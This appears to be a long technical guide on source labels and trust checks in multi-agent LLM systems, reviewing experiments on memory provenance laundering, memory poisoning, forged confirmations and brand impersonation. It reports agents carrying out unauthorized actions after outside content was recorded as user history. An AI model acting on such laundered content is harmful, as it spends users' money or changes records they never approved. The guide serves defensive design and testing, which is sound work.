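|---|---|
| No provenance | 7.85 ± 1.84 |
| Accurate provenance | 7.65 ± 1.21 |
| One agent's confidence falsely set to 0.99 and marked as verified | 6.85 ± 2.66 |

Prakash concludes that unreliable provenance "degrades quality significantly" and is worse than none. The paper gives a significance test only for the difference between accurate and no provenance (p = 0.47). For the false label, the reported figures allow a rough check. If the two sets of 15 tasks are independent samples, the standard error of the difference between them is

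√(1.84²/15 + 2.66²/15) ≈ 0.84

The mean score is 7.85 − 6.85 = 1.00 point lower with the false label, and the standard error of the difference is 0.84, so t ≈ 1.2. If the label had no effect, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur about 24% of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 2.7 points to a gain of about 0.7. If all conditions used the same 15 tasks, comparing scores task by task could give a stronger or weaker result, but the paper doesn't report the paired scores.

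The evidence that the false label did harm is therefore weak. A separate calibration score fell further, from 9.33 to 7.87, but the t value for that drop is about 1.9, still below the usual threshold of about 2.1 for samples of this size. The experiment would have needed about 80 tasks per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a true one-point drop in quality. It also changed the confidence score and the verification mark together, so even a clear result wouldn't have shown which one misled the model.

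The experiment gives no evidence that accurate provenance helped, either. Quality was slightly lower with it than without it.

### False labels and ignored labels

Other experiments give stronger evidence that false labels mislead models. Zhou and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash use their two-step method, then reversed the peers again. The model's accuracy fell by more than 40% because it had learned from the method to use the record, which was now misleading. Zhou and colleagues warn that agents could rely too much on a previously reliable peer that has since failed or come under an attacker's control.

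*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect with news. The researchers gave 12 models three articles on each of 3,855 events, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet, and asked them to choose one. Most models favored the left-leaning and centrist outlets. When the researchers swapped the outlets' names, the choices largely followed the names. Telling the models not to favor any outlet did little and sometimes strengthened the preference. In other tests, models usually treated a brand's name and its web address alike when the two looked similar, and the researchers warn that attackers could exploit this by impersonating a brand.

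Whether false labels or ignored labels are the bigger problem depends on the task. A false label is most dangerous when an agent chooses between similar options, such as hotels or competing valves. Agents are most likely to ignore an accurate label when they have only one claim, when the claim appears several times, or when it comes with persuasive reasoning. Both problems could occur in the same run of the valve chain. The analyst may ignore an accurate "tested by: supplier" label on the only claim it has, and a purchasing agent comparing two valves may choose the worse one because that valve's label falsely names a laboratory.

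Making models more sensitive to labels in general wouldn't solve this, because false labels would also influence them more. The label has to come from the harness or from a check that the sending agent can't fake, such as the "proven" verdict in Proof-Carrying Messages. Even a correct, readable label may not be enough when an agent takes actions, since readable notes about a source have failed to stop agents from acting on its content.

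Telling models in general terms to be unbiased did little, but having them rate the source first helped, as did supplying missing facts. In the shopping requests that Song and colleagues studied, some models justified their choices by assuming that a well-known site would be cheap. Adding the same acceptable price to both items cut the favored site's share by 2.8 to 28.3 points, depending on the model. Stating that the site's address had nothing to do with the price changed the share by at most 1.3 points. For the valve, the equivalent would be to give the analyst the supplier's exact sentence and the test conditions as well as the supplier's name.

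### The label-swap test

Published averages can't tell a builder how one particular agent will behave with one particular prompt. A small experiment can. It holds the claim fixed, swaps the source label and counts how many answers change:

1. Prepare many inputs for the receiving agent in the exact format that its harness uses. All contain the same claim, but the surrounding material varies in order and wording.
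2. Choose a question with a fixed set of answers, where the right answer depends on the source.
3. Run every input with each label. Change the label everywhere that it appears, including in web addresses. In nine of the eleven models that Song and colleagues compared, the address alone accounted for over 80% of the effect of revealing the source.
4. Run every input a second time with one of the labels unchanged. This control measures how often the answer changes by chance.
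5. Count the changed answers in each direction and compare the total with the control.

For the valve, the fixed claim could be "The X200 valve ran 500 hours in tests without failure." The labels are "tested by: supplier" and "tested by: independent laboratory". The question is "May the report state this result without naming who ran the test?" The right answer is no for the supplier, and the builder decides to accept yes for the laboratory. Suppose that 100 inputs give these invented results:

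| | Laboratory label: yes | Laboratory label: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier label: yes | 52 | 6 | 58 |
| Supplier label: no | 24 | 18 | 42 |
| Total | 76 | 24 | 100 |

The answer changed for 30 inputs, 24 in one direction and 6 in the other, compared with 8 inputs in the control run. If the label had no effect, the 30 changes should split about evenly, and a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 0.14% of the time. The label therefore affects the model's answers.

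To test the model's judgement, the builder asks it in a separate call which of the two testers is more reliable. Suppose it names the laboratory in 97 of 100 calls. The model judges the sources correctly but often fails to apply that judgement, since it still gave the wrong answer 58 times out of 100 with the supplier label. A builder who looked only at the 30 changed answers could miss this.

The same inputs can test for the other problems. The builder keeps the supplier label and makes one change at a time:

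| Change to the input | Wrong "yes" answers (invented) |
|---|---|
| None | 58 |
| The claim appears twice | 70 |
| The page text adds "An independent laboratory confirmed this" | 74 |
| The supplier's exact sentence appears beside the claim | 31 |

In this example, a genuine laboratory label produced 76 "yes" answers, and a sentence that anyone could put on a web page had almost the same effect. The exact sentence, which includes the phrase "in our own tests", helped more than anything else the builder tried, but still left 31 errors.

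With only 15 inputs, as in Prakash's experiment, the same rates would produce four or five changed answers, and a split of 4 to 1 or worse comes up by chance 38% of the time. If an input contains several claims, the builder should also run it with the claims in a different order.

The builder should repeat the test whenever the model changes, since one model's result doesn't carry over to the next. Song and colleagues found that newer Qwen and Llama models had stronger source preferences than older ones in the same family.

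## Letting software act on provenance instead of the model

A model that misjudges a source does the most damage when it acts on that misjudgment, by placing an order, sending an email or changing a record. The harness runs the tools for these actions, so it can keep the source labels in its own store and check them whenever the model requests an action. It can then block the order even if the model ignored the label.

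When content arrives, the harness gives it a trust label that records its channel, such as a web page, a company database or an instruction that the user typed. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, stresses that the label does not record truth, because content from an untrusted channel may be accurate and trusted content may be wrong. Ordinary code can assign the label because doing so doesn't require judging whether the content is true.

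The check applies to actions, so the analyst can still read and quote the supplier's page about the valve. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between permission to store information and permission to let it influence a later action.

### The least-trusted-source rule

Agents keep producing new claims, and the harness needs a label for each. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, use this rule, where q is the claim and auth is the authority that its label gives it:

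auth(q) ≤ min { auth(s) : s is a source that supports q }

A derived claim has no more authority than its least trusted source. The only exception is when the platform itself has recorded a human decision covering the same user, target, kind of action and scope. The words "the user confirmed this" in a message have no effect, since anyone can write them.

Xu and colleagues use six trust levels and set a minimum for each kind of action:

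| Level, lowest first | Where the content came from | Actions it can justify |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | No record | None |
| External | Web pages, emails and other outside content | Searching and reading |
| Trusted tool | An authenticated tool | Searching and reading |
| User history | The user's own earlier activity | Also opening a saved workflow or an account page |
| User confirmed | An approval that the interface recorded | Also sending, deleting, buying and changing passwords |
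| System | The platform itself | All of these |

The rule comes from information-flow control, a branch of computer security in which software attaches labels to data and carries them through every computation. *SPA* (2026) applies it to agents, so a summary of a low-integrity email is also low-integrity, even if its wording is neutral. The harness can do this without following the model's reasoning. In *PerMIT* (2026), it controls only what passes in and out of memory and tools, and gives the agent an opaque reference to untrusted content until someone endorses that content.

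### An order for forty valves

Suppose a purchasing agent wants to order 40 X200 valves for $6,000 because "the X200 ran 500 hours without failure". The claim rests on the supplier's page and on an independent laboratory's report, which the company receives through the laboratory's authenticated service. The page is labeled "external" and the report "trusted tool", so the claim gets the lower label, "external". A purchase requires "user confirmed", so the harness blocks the order and asks a buyer to confirm it.

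Adding the supplier's page lowered the claim's label, which would have been "trusted tool" if the claim had rested on the laboratory's report alone. Taking the minimum makes sense when a claim needs all its sources, as when an agent multiplies a price from one page by a quantity from another. Here either source alone would support the claim, and a second one should strengthen it. Cases like this need a separate rule for corroboration.

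Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, has one. If an important value in an action came from untrusted content, the action can go ahead only when at least two independent trusted parties vouch for the value, or when the user gives a fresh approval. Applied to the choice of valve, the rule gives these outcomes:

| Support for ordering the X200 | Trusted parties that vouch for it | Outcome |
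|---|---|---|
| Supplier's page | 0 | Ask the buyer |
| Supplier's page and a distributor's copy of it | 0 | Ask the buyer |
| Supplier's page and one approved laboratory | 1 | Ask the buyer |
| Supplier's page and two approved laboratories | 2 | Place the order |

Xu and colleagues are stricter, since under their policy a purchase needs the buyer's confirmation however many laboratories agree.

Louck's approval is a single-use token for one exact action. It includes the tool, the value in question, the amount, the time and a random number. If the agent changes the amount to $60,000 after the buyer has approved $6,000, the token no longer matches and the harness blocks the order. The token can't ensure that the buyer reads carefully, so the approval screen should show the supplier's sentence, including "in our own tests".

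### Memory that hides its source

Xu and colleagues studied agents with long-term memory. In one task, the agent reads outside content and a model condenses it into a short memory, much as compaction condenses a working context. In a later task, the agent retrieves the memory and may act on it. If a web page mentions a workflow for a future job, the memory might describe that workflow as the user's own. They call this memory provenance laundering. The memory may contain nothing that looks malicious, because its only flaw is the missing source.

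Six open models wrote memories for 96 malicious scenarios derived from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents use banking, travel, messaging and office tools. The laundering rate is the share of these scenarios in which the model's memory recorded outside content as user history, an established workflow or something like a confirmation. A second measure was how often the agent then carried out the unauthorized action.

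| Model that wrote the memory | Laundering rate | Unauthorized action |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.958 | 0.052 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.990 | 0.083 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.000 | 0.104 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 1.000 | 0.490 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.000 | 0.125 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.969 | 0.052 |

Mistral's memories hid the source in 93 of 96 scenarios but led to harm in only five, so a team that monitored only harmful actions would have missed most of these cases. The harm rate was probably low because the agents could do little with these summaries. They completed none of the 24 harmless tasks in the same set with Mistral's memories, and one with Qwen2.5 14B's. In a set of synthetic scenarios, the same six models' memories led to harm in 27% to 100% of cases.

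In the next experiment, Xu and colleagues had the memory writer include readable notes about the source, first without a gate and then with one that compared the platform's own labels with the risk of the action.

| Scenarios and memory writer | Harm with ordinary memory | Harm with readable source notes | Harm with notes and gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, Qwen2.5 3B | 0.867 | 0.967 | 0 |
| Synthetic, Llama 3 8B | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 |
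| AgentDojo, Qwen2.5 3B | 0.083 | 0.219 | 0 |

In three sets of scenarios, the notes alone prevented no harm, and in one of them, AgentDojo, the number of harmful actions rose from 8 to 21. In a fourth set, built from recorded agent runs, the notes alone cut harm to zero, but Xu and colleagues attribute this to how they converted the runs. The failures in the first three sets fit the evidence that models often read a source label correctly but don't act on it.

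The gate let no unauthorized action through and allowed every harmless action that a user had confirmed. A gate without reliable labels also stopped the attacks, but in the synthetic scenarios it blocked all the harmless actions too. A variant that filtered the annotated memories before the agent acted did as well as the full system. The experiment is therefore good evidence for a check outside the model, but weaker evidence that the check has to be this gate.

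The gate must also identify which memory an action relies on. It first checks the request for explicit memory identifiers. If there are none, it matches the action's target, such as an account or a web address, against the stored records. If several records match, it uses the lowest label. A buyer's confirmed order for pumps therefore can't authorize an order for valves.

### When the labels are wrong

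The perfect score is partly due to the test's design. The gate checks for a record of the user's confirmation, which the harmless cases included and the malicious ones did not. The test shows that the code applied this rule correctly, but it is weaker evidence of how the gate would perform in real work, where many legitimate actions would arrive without a confirmation and someone would have to supply one.

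The guarantee also assumes that the platform assigns every label correctly. Source labels have to come from the channel, confirmations from events in the user interface, and risk levels from the definitions of the tools. Xu and colleagues damaged the labels in 726 scenarios from recorded runs to see what would happen:

| Damage to the labels | Malicious actions that went through | Confirmed harmless actions that went through |
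|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% |
| 20% of source labels missing | 0% | 81.4% |
| 10% of confirmations forged | 8.8% | 100% |
| 10% of risk levels lowered | 11.2% | 100% |

When a label is missing, the gate assumes the lowest trust level and the user has to approve some extra actions, but a false label removes the protection. Having a model guess the missing source from the memory's wording is not an adequate replacement for the label. A strict version of that method blocked every harmless action, and a permissive one let 98.4% of the attacks through.

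Xu and colleagues studied single agents, and they list the transfer of authority between agents among the topics they do not fully cover. In a chain of agents, each harness would have to send its labels in separate fields, and a signature on the handoff should cover the labels so that nobody can raise one on the way.

### Labels that pass through a trusted agent

If the analyst's harness labeled each message by its sender, the supplier's page would gain the authority of a company agent after one hop. The company runs the summarizer and trusts it, so the summarizer's sentence about the valve would get a high-trust label even though it came from the supplier's page.

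*When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (Singh, 2026) simulates a memory system that weights each new report by the lower of two scores, one for its channel and one for how confident its wording is. Confident wording therefore can't raise a report above its channel's limit. This limit matters because the component that scores wording gave 0.96 out of 1 to false statements in an authoritative style and 0.25 to hedged ones. In 400 trials that set up to 50 false reports from a low-trust channel against four trusted reports, the stored belief never changed.

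The same false reports then arrived through a trusted tool. The false belief won every time if the memory gave them the tool's label, and never if it kept the label of their original source. Trust tiers therefore protect a chain only if every hop keeps the original source's label. Singh says the defense requires this tracking but did not build it.

Louck built a version for a single agent's memory. A tool's output gets the lowest label of anything that went into the call, so the harness doesn't need to know what happened inside the tool. In tests with eight models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, laundered content led to a harmful action in 68% of runs with no defense. The rate was also 68% with a defense that scored the text for trustworthiness, and 47% with one that followed recorded links between memories. With labels that followed the origin, it was zero in 192 runs for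 each type of laundering. The labels also survived Mem0, a commercial memory product that rewrites what it stores, because the monitor kept them separate from the text. Like the gate of Xu and colleagues, the design depends on content being labeled correctly when it enters. Louck does not cover memory shared by several agents.

Karunanidhi's memory system, Aegis, lets a caller give its content a lower trust level than its own, but never a higher one. The summarizer's harness can mark its message "external" because the content came from the supplier, and the next harness can accept that label without further proof. The summarizer's harness can't mark the message "user confirmed". Harnesses still need to track provenance, because a trusted summarizer can follow this rule and still leave its usual label on the supplier's claim.

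### True information from low-trust channels

Every rule of this kind also holds back true information. When Singh sent correct updates through a channel with a trust level of 0.3, the memory's accuracy on conflicting reports fell from 100% to 54% on average, and to 21% where the reports were noisiest.

Karunanidhi measured a larger loss in Aegis, which uses trust to decide which memories the model sees. Aegis ranks memories by a weighted sum of their similarity to the question and their trust. Untrusted content scores 0 for trust and ordinary conversation scores 0.7. With the default weights of 0.15 for trust and 0.60 for similarity, a trusted memory has a head start of 0.15 × 0.7 = 0.105. An untrusted memory overcomes it by being more similar to the question by

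0.105 / 0.60 = 0.175

The experimenter planted plain false statements, worded like the questions, that made up 1.2% of the memories. Accuracy on 120 questions about long chat histories fell from 0.850 to 0.300. The default weights raised it only to 0.317, because the false statements were 0.32 more similar to the questions than the true evidence was.

With weights of 0.35 for trust and 0.45 for similarity, the required advantage rose to 0.35 × 0.7 / 0.45 = 0.544. That kept out most of the false statements, and accuracy recovered to 0.475. Karunanidhi then removed the attack and labeled the true evidence as untrusted. Accuracy fell from 0.858 to 0.042 because no evidence reached the model for any of the 120 questions. The model declined to answer in 96.2% of cases.

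Karunanidhi concludes that no setting of the trust weight would work. This conclusion is based on the arithmetic and on two settings, so a value between them might do better on other data. Karunanidhi instead proposes a quota, which nobody has tested, that would reserve some of the model's context for untrusted content and limit the share that content can fill.

These results favor a strict check on actions and a looser one on reading. Much of what a buyer can learn about a valve comes from suppliers and public pages, and a recall notice for the X200 might first appear on an engineers' forum. The analyst would miss the notice if the harness hid untrusted content, but would still see it if the strict check applied to the order. An untrusted warning should never authorize an order, but the harness could reasonably let it pause one. A person would then need to decide whether to proceed, since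 a competitor could plant a false recall notice.

The system also needs a way to raise a label. When Louck removed the rule on independent parties and user approval, no attacks got through, but the agents completed only 77% of legitimate tasks, down from 96%.

### One label for each claim

Under the least-trusted-source rule, trust labels can only go down. A summary of forty reliable documents and one forum post gets the forum post's label, and so does everything that later agents write from it. Security researchers call this label creep.

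In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated label creep without a language model, using secrecy labels, which spread in the same way. Each simulated task had 20 tool calls, some of which introduced a restrictive label, and each agent kept every restrictive label that reached it. They compared several ways of connecting five agents with an ideal layout in which messages took no detours. When four calls introduced the label, a star layout, in which everything goes through one central agent, put about five percentage points more of the calls under the restrictive label than the ideal did. Direct links between all agents matched the ideal.

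Adding agents also reduced the spread, but the number of links to monitor grew quickly, from 10 for five fully connected agents to 190 for twenty. Keeping the sensitive calls with a few agents helped as well. Even the ideal layout did not prevent the loss, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need a controlled way to relax labels.

Labeling each claim separately avoids much of the problem. Suppose the summarizer's message contains the supplier's claim about 500 hours and a price from the company's contract database. A single label for the whole message would make both "external", but with separate labels the price stays "trusted tool". Xu and colleagues apply their rule to individual claims, which they define as links between a stretch of memory and one argument of an action, such as a recipient or an account.

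But one model read both sources before it wrote either claim, so a misleading sentence on the supplier's page could cause it to misstate the price while the price still pointed to the database. The label would then miss a source that influenced the price. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists how finely to label a model's context among the open challenges. The harness can check a price or an account number against the database, but it usually can't check a free paraphrase this way, so the label of the whole message is safer for a paraphrase.

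Another approach is to find out which sources the output used. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates this from the model's attention, the internal weights that determine how much each word it writes draws on each earlier word. The tool learns from labeled examples which attention patterns indicate that a source was used. On calls from real open-source programs, 12% to 14% of the inputs were not used in the output. With the threshold set to miss about 1% of the used inputs, the tool correctly dismissed 43.9% to 65.6% of the unused ones. In a test with an agent, it removed about half of the unnecessary labels. It can't help when a summary did use the forum post, and at a 1% miss rate an untrusted source will occasionally lose its label.

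### Grading the agents that handled a claim

The labels so far describe where content came from but not how reliable the agents that handled it are, even though the summarizer dropped "in our own tests". *Grading the Narrators* (Raja, 2026) adds agent reliability, using a method from the study of hadith, the reports of what the Prophet Muhammad said and did. Muslim scholars required each report to come with its isnād, the full chain of people who passed it on, and they compiled assessments of every transmitter.

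In Raja's framework, a handler can be a source, a person, an extraction program or a particular version of a model. Each handler has one of four grades, from reliable to rejected, and a separate grade for each subject, because a model that is accurate about dates may be poor at equations. A new model version starts without a grade. A chain's grade can be no higher than the lowest grade in it, and a chain with a missing step counts as weak at best. The grade can rise if a second chain with no handler in common delivers the same claim and one of the corroborating chains meets a minimum standard.

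The framework then checks the claim against what the system already holds, whatever the chain's grade. The two results together determine what happens:

| Chain | Claim agrees with existing knowledge | Claim contradicts it | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete, all handlers reliable | Use | Send to a person | Use with a caveat |
| Complete, a handler ungraded or only acceptable | Use with a caveat, look for a second chain | Hold for review | Hold for review |
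| Weak handler or missing step | Hold until a second chain appears | Quarantine | Hold for review |
| Rejected handler | Reject | Reject | Reject |

In the valve order, the chains for the supplier's page and the laboratory's report are not independent if the same reader and summarizer handled both, because the summarizer could introduce the same error into each. Raja's independence check compares the handlers, their model families and the original sources, so the company would have to route the report through other agents, preferably ones that run on a different family of models.

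Raja tested the framework on 20,000 claims from physics textbooks. He used code to corrupt some of them at a different rate for each of four handlers: 1% and 18% for two versions of an extraction program, and 2% and 15% for two ingestion models. The system graded the handlers on 30% of the claims and applied the grades to the rest. It identified the model with the 15% rate as unreliable and quarantined the 4,057 remaining claims (29%) that had passed through a rejected handler.

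Most of the quarantined claims were probably sound. The rejected model corrupted 15% of what it handled. Even if all of them had also gone through the worse extraction program, only about 1 − 0.85 × 0.82 ≈ 30% would have been corrupted.

The system graded three of the four handlers correctly but gave no grade to the worst, the program with the 18% rate. Raja explains that too few claims had passed through it to earn it a grade in any subject. That is hard to reconcile with the experiment as described, in which each claim received a version of the program uniformly at random. Whatever the cause, an agent without a grade can be the most dangerous one in the chain, so a builder should track how much evidence supports each grade.

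None of the claims the system released were corrupted, compared with about 16% of those released by a baseline that used a confidence score. But the system released only 4.8% of all claims. The component that compared claims with existing knowledge mostly matched words, and it could not reach a verdict on most real prose, so those claims went to review. Raja could not compare the two methods at the same release rate and reports that comparison as inconclusive.

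The corroboration rule worked as designed in three sets of texts, though Raja did not measure whether the claims it raised were more often true. The program found only 104 matching pairs among 22,372 sentences in two physics textbooks by different authors, so a second chain may often be unavailable even for well-covered subjects. When one is available, two sources with no handler in common can still repeat the same mistake, and Raja's check cannot detect this.

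## Testing a chain and finding the hop that broke it

Trust labels and support checks only work on the records that reach them, so a builder has to measure how often the chain delivers a good record. The most direct way is to send claims through the chain whose sources the builder already knows.

### Planting claims with known sources

To test message passing, Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, used a program to write short project briefs, each from twelve invented facts such as a deadline or the name of a task's owner. A model then restated each brief over six hops. Zeng could score every message against the program's list of facts instead of treating another model's output as the truth. Because the facts were invented, the scoring model couldn't answer from general knowledge.

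To test provenance, a builder has to plant sources along with the facts:

1. Write a page for each claim, with an invented value and a qualifier such as "in our own tests". Add decoys, such as a page that gives the same 500 hours for a different valve.
2. Save a list that pairs each claim with its page and exact sentence, and store a hash of the list before the run.
3. Run the whole chain with the models, prompts and context limits that it will have in production. Save every message and record, and the full context before each compaction.
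4. Find each planted claim in the final report and take the four measurements described below.

The decoys test for mistakes about which entry a number refers to, the error that Alfaqeeh and colleagues found hardest to handle in AI-written papers. Fixing the list in advance makes omissions visible, which *ClaimReceipt* (2026) treats as a requirement for verifying agents. An investigator needs the saved contexts to work out which compaction removed a piece of information, as *TrajectoryDB* (2026) explains.

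Testing with a better model than the one in production would give a misleading result. In Zeng's experiment, a strong model preserved at least 97.3% of the facts after six hops in every message format, while a model with 1.5 billion parameters preserved between 61.2% and 81.7%. Zeng's agents had to restate the whole brief, whereas a summarizer that condenses forty pages will probably lose more, so the planted pages should be mixed with ordinary material of the usual length.

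Planted material can also be too easy to spot. In *CatchBench*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested methods for finding agents' failures and found a flaw in one of their data sources. A rule that used only the order of permissions in a configuration found all 510 unnecessary ones with no false alarms. They now require planted faults to match a documented kind of failure, leave no trivial marker, resemble clean runs and have labels that don't depend on the detector. People must also confirm that the faults are real. Neither of their two sets of planted faults meets all these requirements. For the valve, the planted pages should therefore look like other suppliers' pages.

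### Four separate measurements

The builder first counts how many planted claims in the final report still have a complete record. A good summary leaves some claims out, so the task should require the planted ones, and the builder should count any missing claims separately. The builder has to compare the report with the original list, because a stage-by-stage score such as Cao and Dou's preservation rate doesn't measure how many records survive the whole chain.

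Code then checks whether each record is the right one by comparing its page identifier and quoted span with the list. Searching the report for the right number is not enough. Zeng scored each message with an exact text search and with a model that answered questions from the message alone. When the small model passed on the briefs, the text search scored three of the five formats 3 to 5 points higher than the question-answering model did. Zeng attributes the gap to messages that kept the names and numbers but confused how they were related.

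A person or a model should judge whether the source supports the final wording. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) uses a five-level scale for this, because a yes-or-no judgment can miss a claim that has lost a critical qualifier. The builder should first test the judge on pairs of claims and sources with known answers. *Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) did this with 384 pairs. A rule that counted shared words accepted 32.3% of the unsupported claims, and a stricter rule that also looked for conflicts accepted 7.3%.

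The last measurement is whether the verifier detects tampering. The builder alters copies of valid records, for example by changing a quotation, a position or the order of events, and submits them to the verifier. Some copies should contain a genuine record that belongs to another claim or run. These swaps are harder to catch because the record and the run's log each pass their own checks. When Hu and colleagues moved records from one claim to another, a system with citations and a separate log caught 18.0% of the swaps. Adding a shared run number raised this to 22.7%. A single hash over the claim, its position in the answer, the source passage and the log caught 99.2%.

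The test must also include unaltered records, since a verifier that rejected everything would catch every attack. Hu and colleagues' verifier wrongly rejected 0.3% of unaltered records.

Averaging these results hides the fault. In another test, Hu and colleagues made 160 changes to valid records. The verifier rejected all 144 that damaged the record's structure and accepted all 16 in which the claim shared words with a source that didn't support it. The combined score would be 90%, although the verifier missed every error of the second kind.

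Three invented chains show the same problem:

| Measurement | Chain A | Chain B | Chain C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A record arrives | 210 of 300 | 300 of 300 | 300 of 300 |
| It names the right source | 210 of 210 | 300 of 300 | 300 of 300 |
| The source supports the final wording | 210 of 210 | 210 of 300 | 300 of 300 |
| The verifier rejects an altered record | 300 of 300 | 300 of 300 | 210 of 300 |
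| Average | 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% |

Chain A needs code that copies the record's fields, chain B needs to give its writers the original sentences, and chain C needs a better verifier.

A chain can pass all four measurements and still fail if the receiving model ignores the record. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (2026) describes models that repeated an operation even though the handoff message correctly marked it as complete. The label-swap test can show whether a model uses the record it receives.

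### How many claims to plant

Suppose the chain loses a record with probability p, independently for each claim. The chance that it loses none of n records is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest loss rate that a clean test leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a test finds no lost records, the 95% upper confidence bound on the chain's loss rate is 0.99% for 300 claims and 9.5% for 30. The shortcut 3/n approximates these as 1% and 10%. A chain that loses one record in ten would still pass a 30-claim test about 4% of the time.

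| Planted claims | Losses found | Loss rates ruled out with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | Above 9.5% |
| 100 | 0 | Above 3.0% |
| 300 | 0 | Above 1.0% |
| 300 | 1 | Above 1.6% |
| 473 | 1 | Above 1.0% |

These figures apply to each kind of claim separately. If only 30 of the 300 claims have a qualifier, finding no lost qualifiers does little to rule out a loss rate below 10%.

The claims must also be independent. Suppose the builder plants 20 claims in each of 15 runs, and one formatting error can destroy every record in a run. In the worst case, the test has only 15 independent trials and rules out only rates above 18%, so it's better to use more runs with fewer claims in each. Zhao and colleagues similarly excluded one benchmark because they couldn't treat several faults planted in copies of the same run as independent.

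The formula is less useful for tampering tests, because the verifier is ordinary code and gives the same answer every time. Testing many kinds of alteration tells you more than repeating one 300 times.

If the test finds a loss, the builder should fix the cause and write new claims for the next test. Rerunning the same test until it finds no loss would invalidate the calculation, and a prompt tuned on the old claims might work only for them.

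### Tracing a mistake back to an agent

With planted claims, the builder can find the faulty hop by repeating the first three measurements on each saved message and looking for the earliest message that fails. In the valve chain, the reader's note would pass, and the summarizer's message would fail because it lacks the words "in our own tests".

Later agents are unlikely to repair such an error. Zeng replaced a name with a wrong one after the third hop, and the wrong name remained after the sixth hop in 83% to 100% of chains, depending on the format. Nothing else in the messages contradicted it.

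In real work, nobody has a list of the right sources. Hirsch and colleagues developed a method for this case and applied it to the research systems AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. They first turn the trace, a log, into a numbered series of events, each labeled with the agent responsible. A separate program for each system then works out what every agent received and wrote. In AI-Q, for example, an agent may leave its findings in a file, so the program credits the text to whichever agent last wrote that file.

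A language model, GPT-5 mini, then judges one sentence at a time against the writing agent's own inputs:

1. It copies out every passage in the inputs that supports the sentence. If the passages don't fully support it, the sentence is a hallucination.
2. It identifies which sources the inputs cite for each passage.
3. It sets aside the uncited passages. If the rest no longer support the sentence, the agent relied on uncited input.
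4. It identifies the sources that the sentence itself cites.
5. If there are none, the error is an uncited output. Otherwise, it keeps only the passages whose sources all appear in the sentence's citations. If these don't support the sentence, its citations are insufficient.

The test assumes that an agent's inputs are correct, so the agent doesn't fail for repeating a mistake in them. To trace an error in the final report, the method first tests the agent that wrote the sentence containing it. If that agent passes, the method tests the agents that wrote the supporting passages, and continues back until an agent fails or it reaches an original document.

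One error began in AI-Q's search tool, which returned a claim that a US Space Force office would put tracking data into shared databases. None of the retrieved pages contained that claim. The researcher agent repeated it with the pages' addresses, and the main agent accurately summarized the researcher's note. Both agents passed the local test, so the error was attributed to the search tool.

The table gives results from 20 research questions. The middle column gives each agent's error rate in up to ten sampled sentences per question. The last column gives each agent's share of the traced errors in the final reports.

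| System | Agent | Its sentences with a mistake | Share of final-report errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | Main agent, which writes the report | 30.9% | 84.7% |
| AI-Q | Researcher | 70.8% | 14.8% |
| AI-Q | Searcher, summaries | 62.0% | 0.4% |
| MS-Agent | Main agent, which edits the report | 16.8% | 52.6% |
| MS-Agent | Reporter, which drafts it | 61.6% | 47.4% |
| MS-Agent | Researcher | 46.6% | None |
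| MS-Agent | Searcher, summaries | 0.9% | None |
| TrajectoryKit | Main agent, which writes the report | 92.5% | 100% |
| TrajectoryKit | Researcher | 50.0% | None |
| TrajectoryKit | Searcher, summaries | 14.9% | None |

The agents that write the reports thus account for nearly all the errors, although AI-Q's researcher makes mistakes more than twice as often as its main agent. One reason is that much of what a researcher writes never reaches the report. The method also works backward and stops at the first mistake it finds, so if the researcher and the main agent both damage a claim, it counts only the main agent's mistake. The last column therefore understates how much the earlier agents contribute to the errors.

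The systems also fail in different ways. Citation errors made up about 70% of the errors by AI-Q's main agent and 99% of those by MS-Agent's main agent. In TrajectoryKit, which uses one small model throughout, 95% of the final-report errors were hallucinations. Hirsch and colleagues suggest that the model's capability explains this difference better than the arrangement of the agents, but they didn't test this by running the same system with different models.

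They used the results to change AI-Q. Telling the main agent not to use information without citations raised the share of supported claims by about five percentage points, as much as replacing the researchers' notes with snippets had. The main agent's share of the errors fell to 77.0% and the researcher's rose to 23.0%. The researcher didn't necessarily get worse, since fixing one agent's errors raises the other's share. Builders comparing versions should count errors as well as shares.

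The judge can be wrong. Two people labeled each of 50 sentences from AI-Q, with a third settling disagreements, and the method chose the same label in 76% of cases. With so few sentences, the true agreement could be from about 63% to 86%. The check didn't include the other two systems. Blaming a researcher requires two such judgments in a row, first that the main agent wasn't at fault and then that the researcher was. The method is good enough to show which agent needs attention, but a person should confirm its judgment on any single claim.

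### Citations to internal notes

Tracing is harder when MS-Agent's agents cite internal notes. Hirsch and colleagues accept these citations between agents, because the next agent can open the note, but discard them in the final report. The same citation is therefore correct on one hop and an error on the next, even when the note fully supports the sentence.

Some citations need a further lookup because, when sources disagree, MS-Agent creates a record of the conflict that lists the relevant notes, and those notes list the addresses. The method also credits every sentence in a note with all of the note's addresses, which may hide some of the researchers' citation errors.

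### When several companies run the agents

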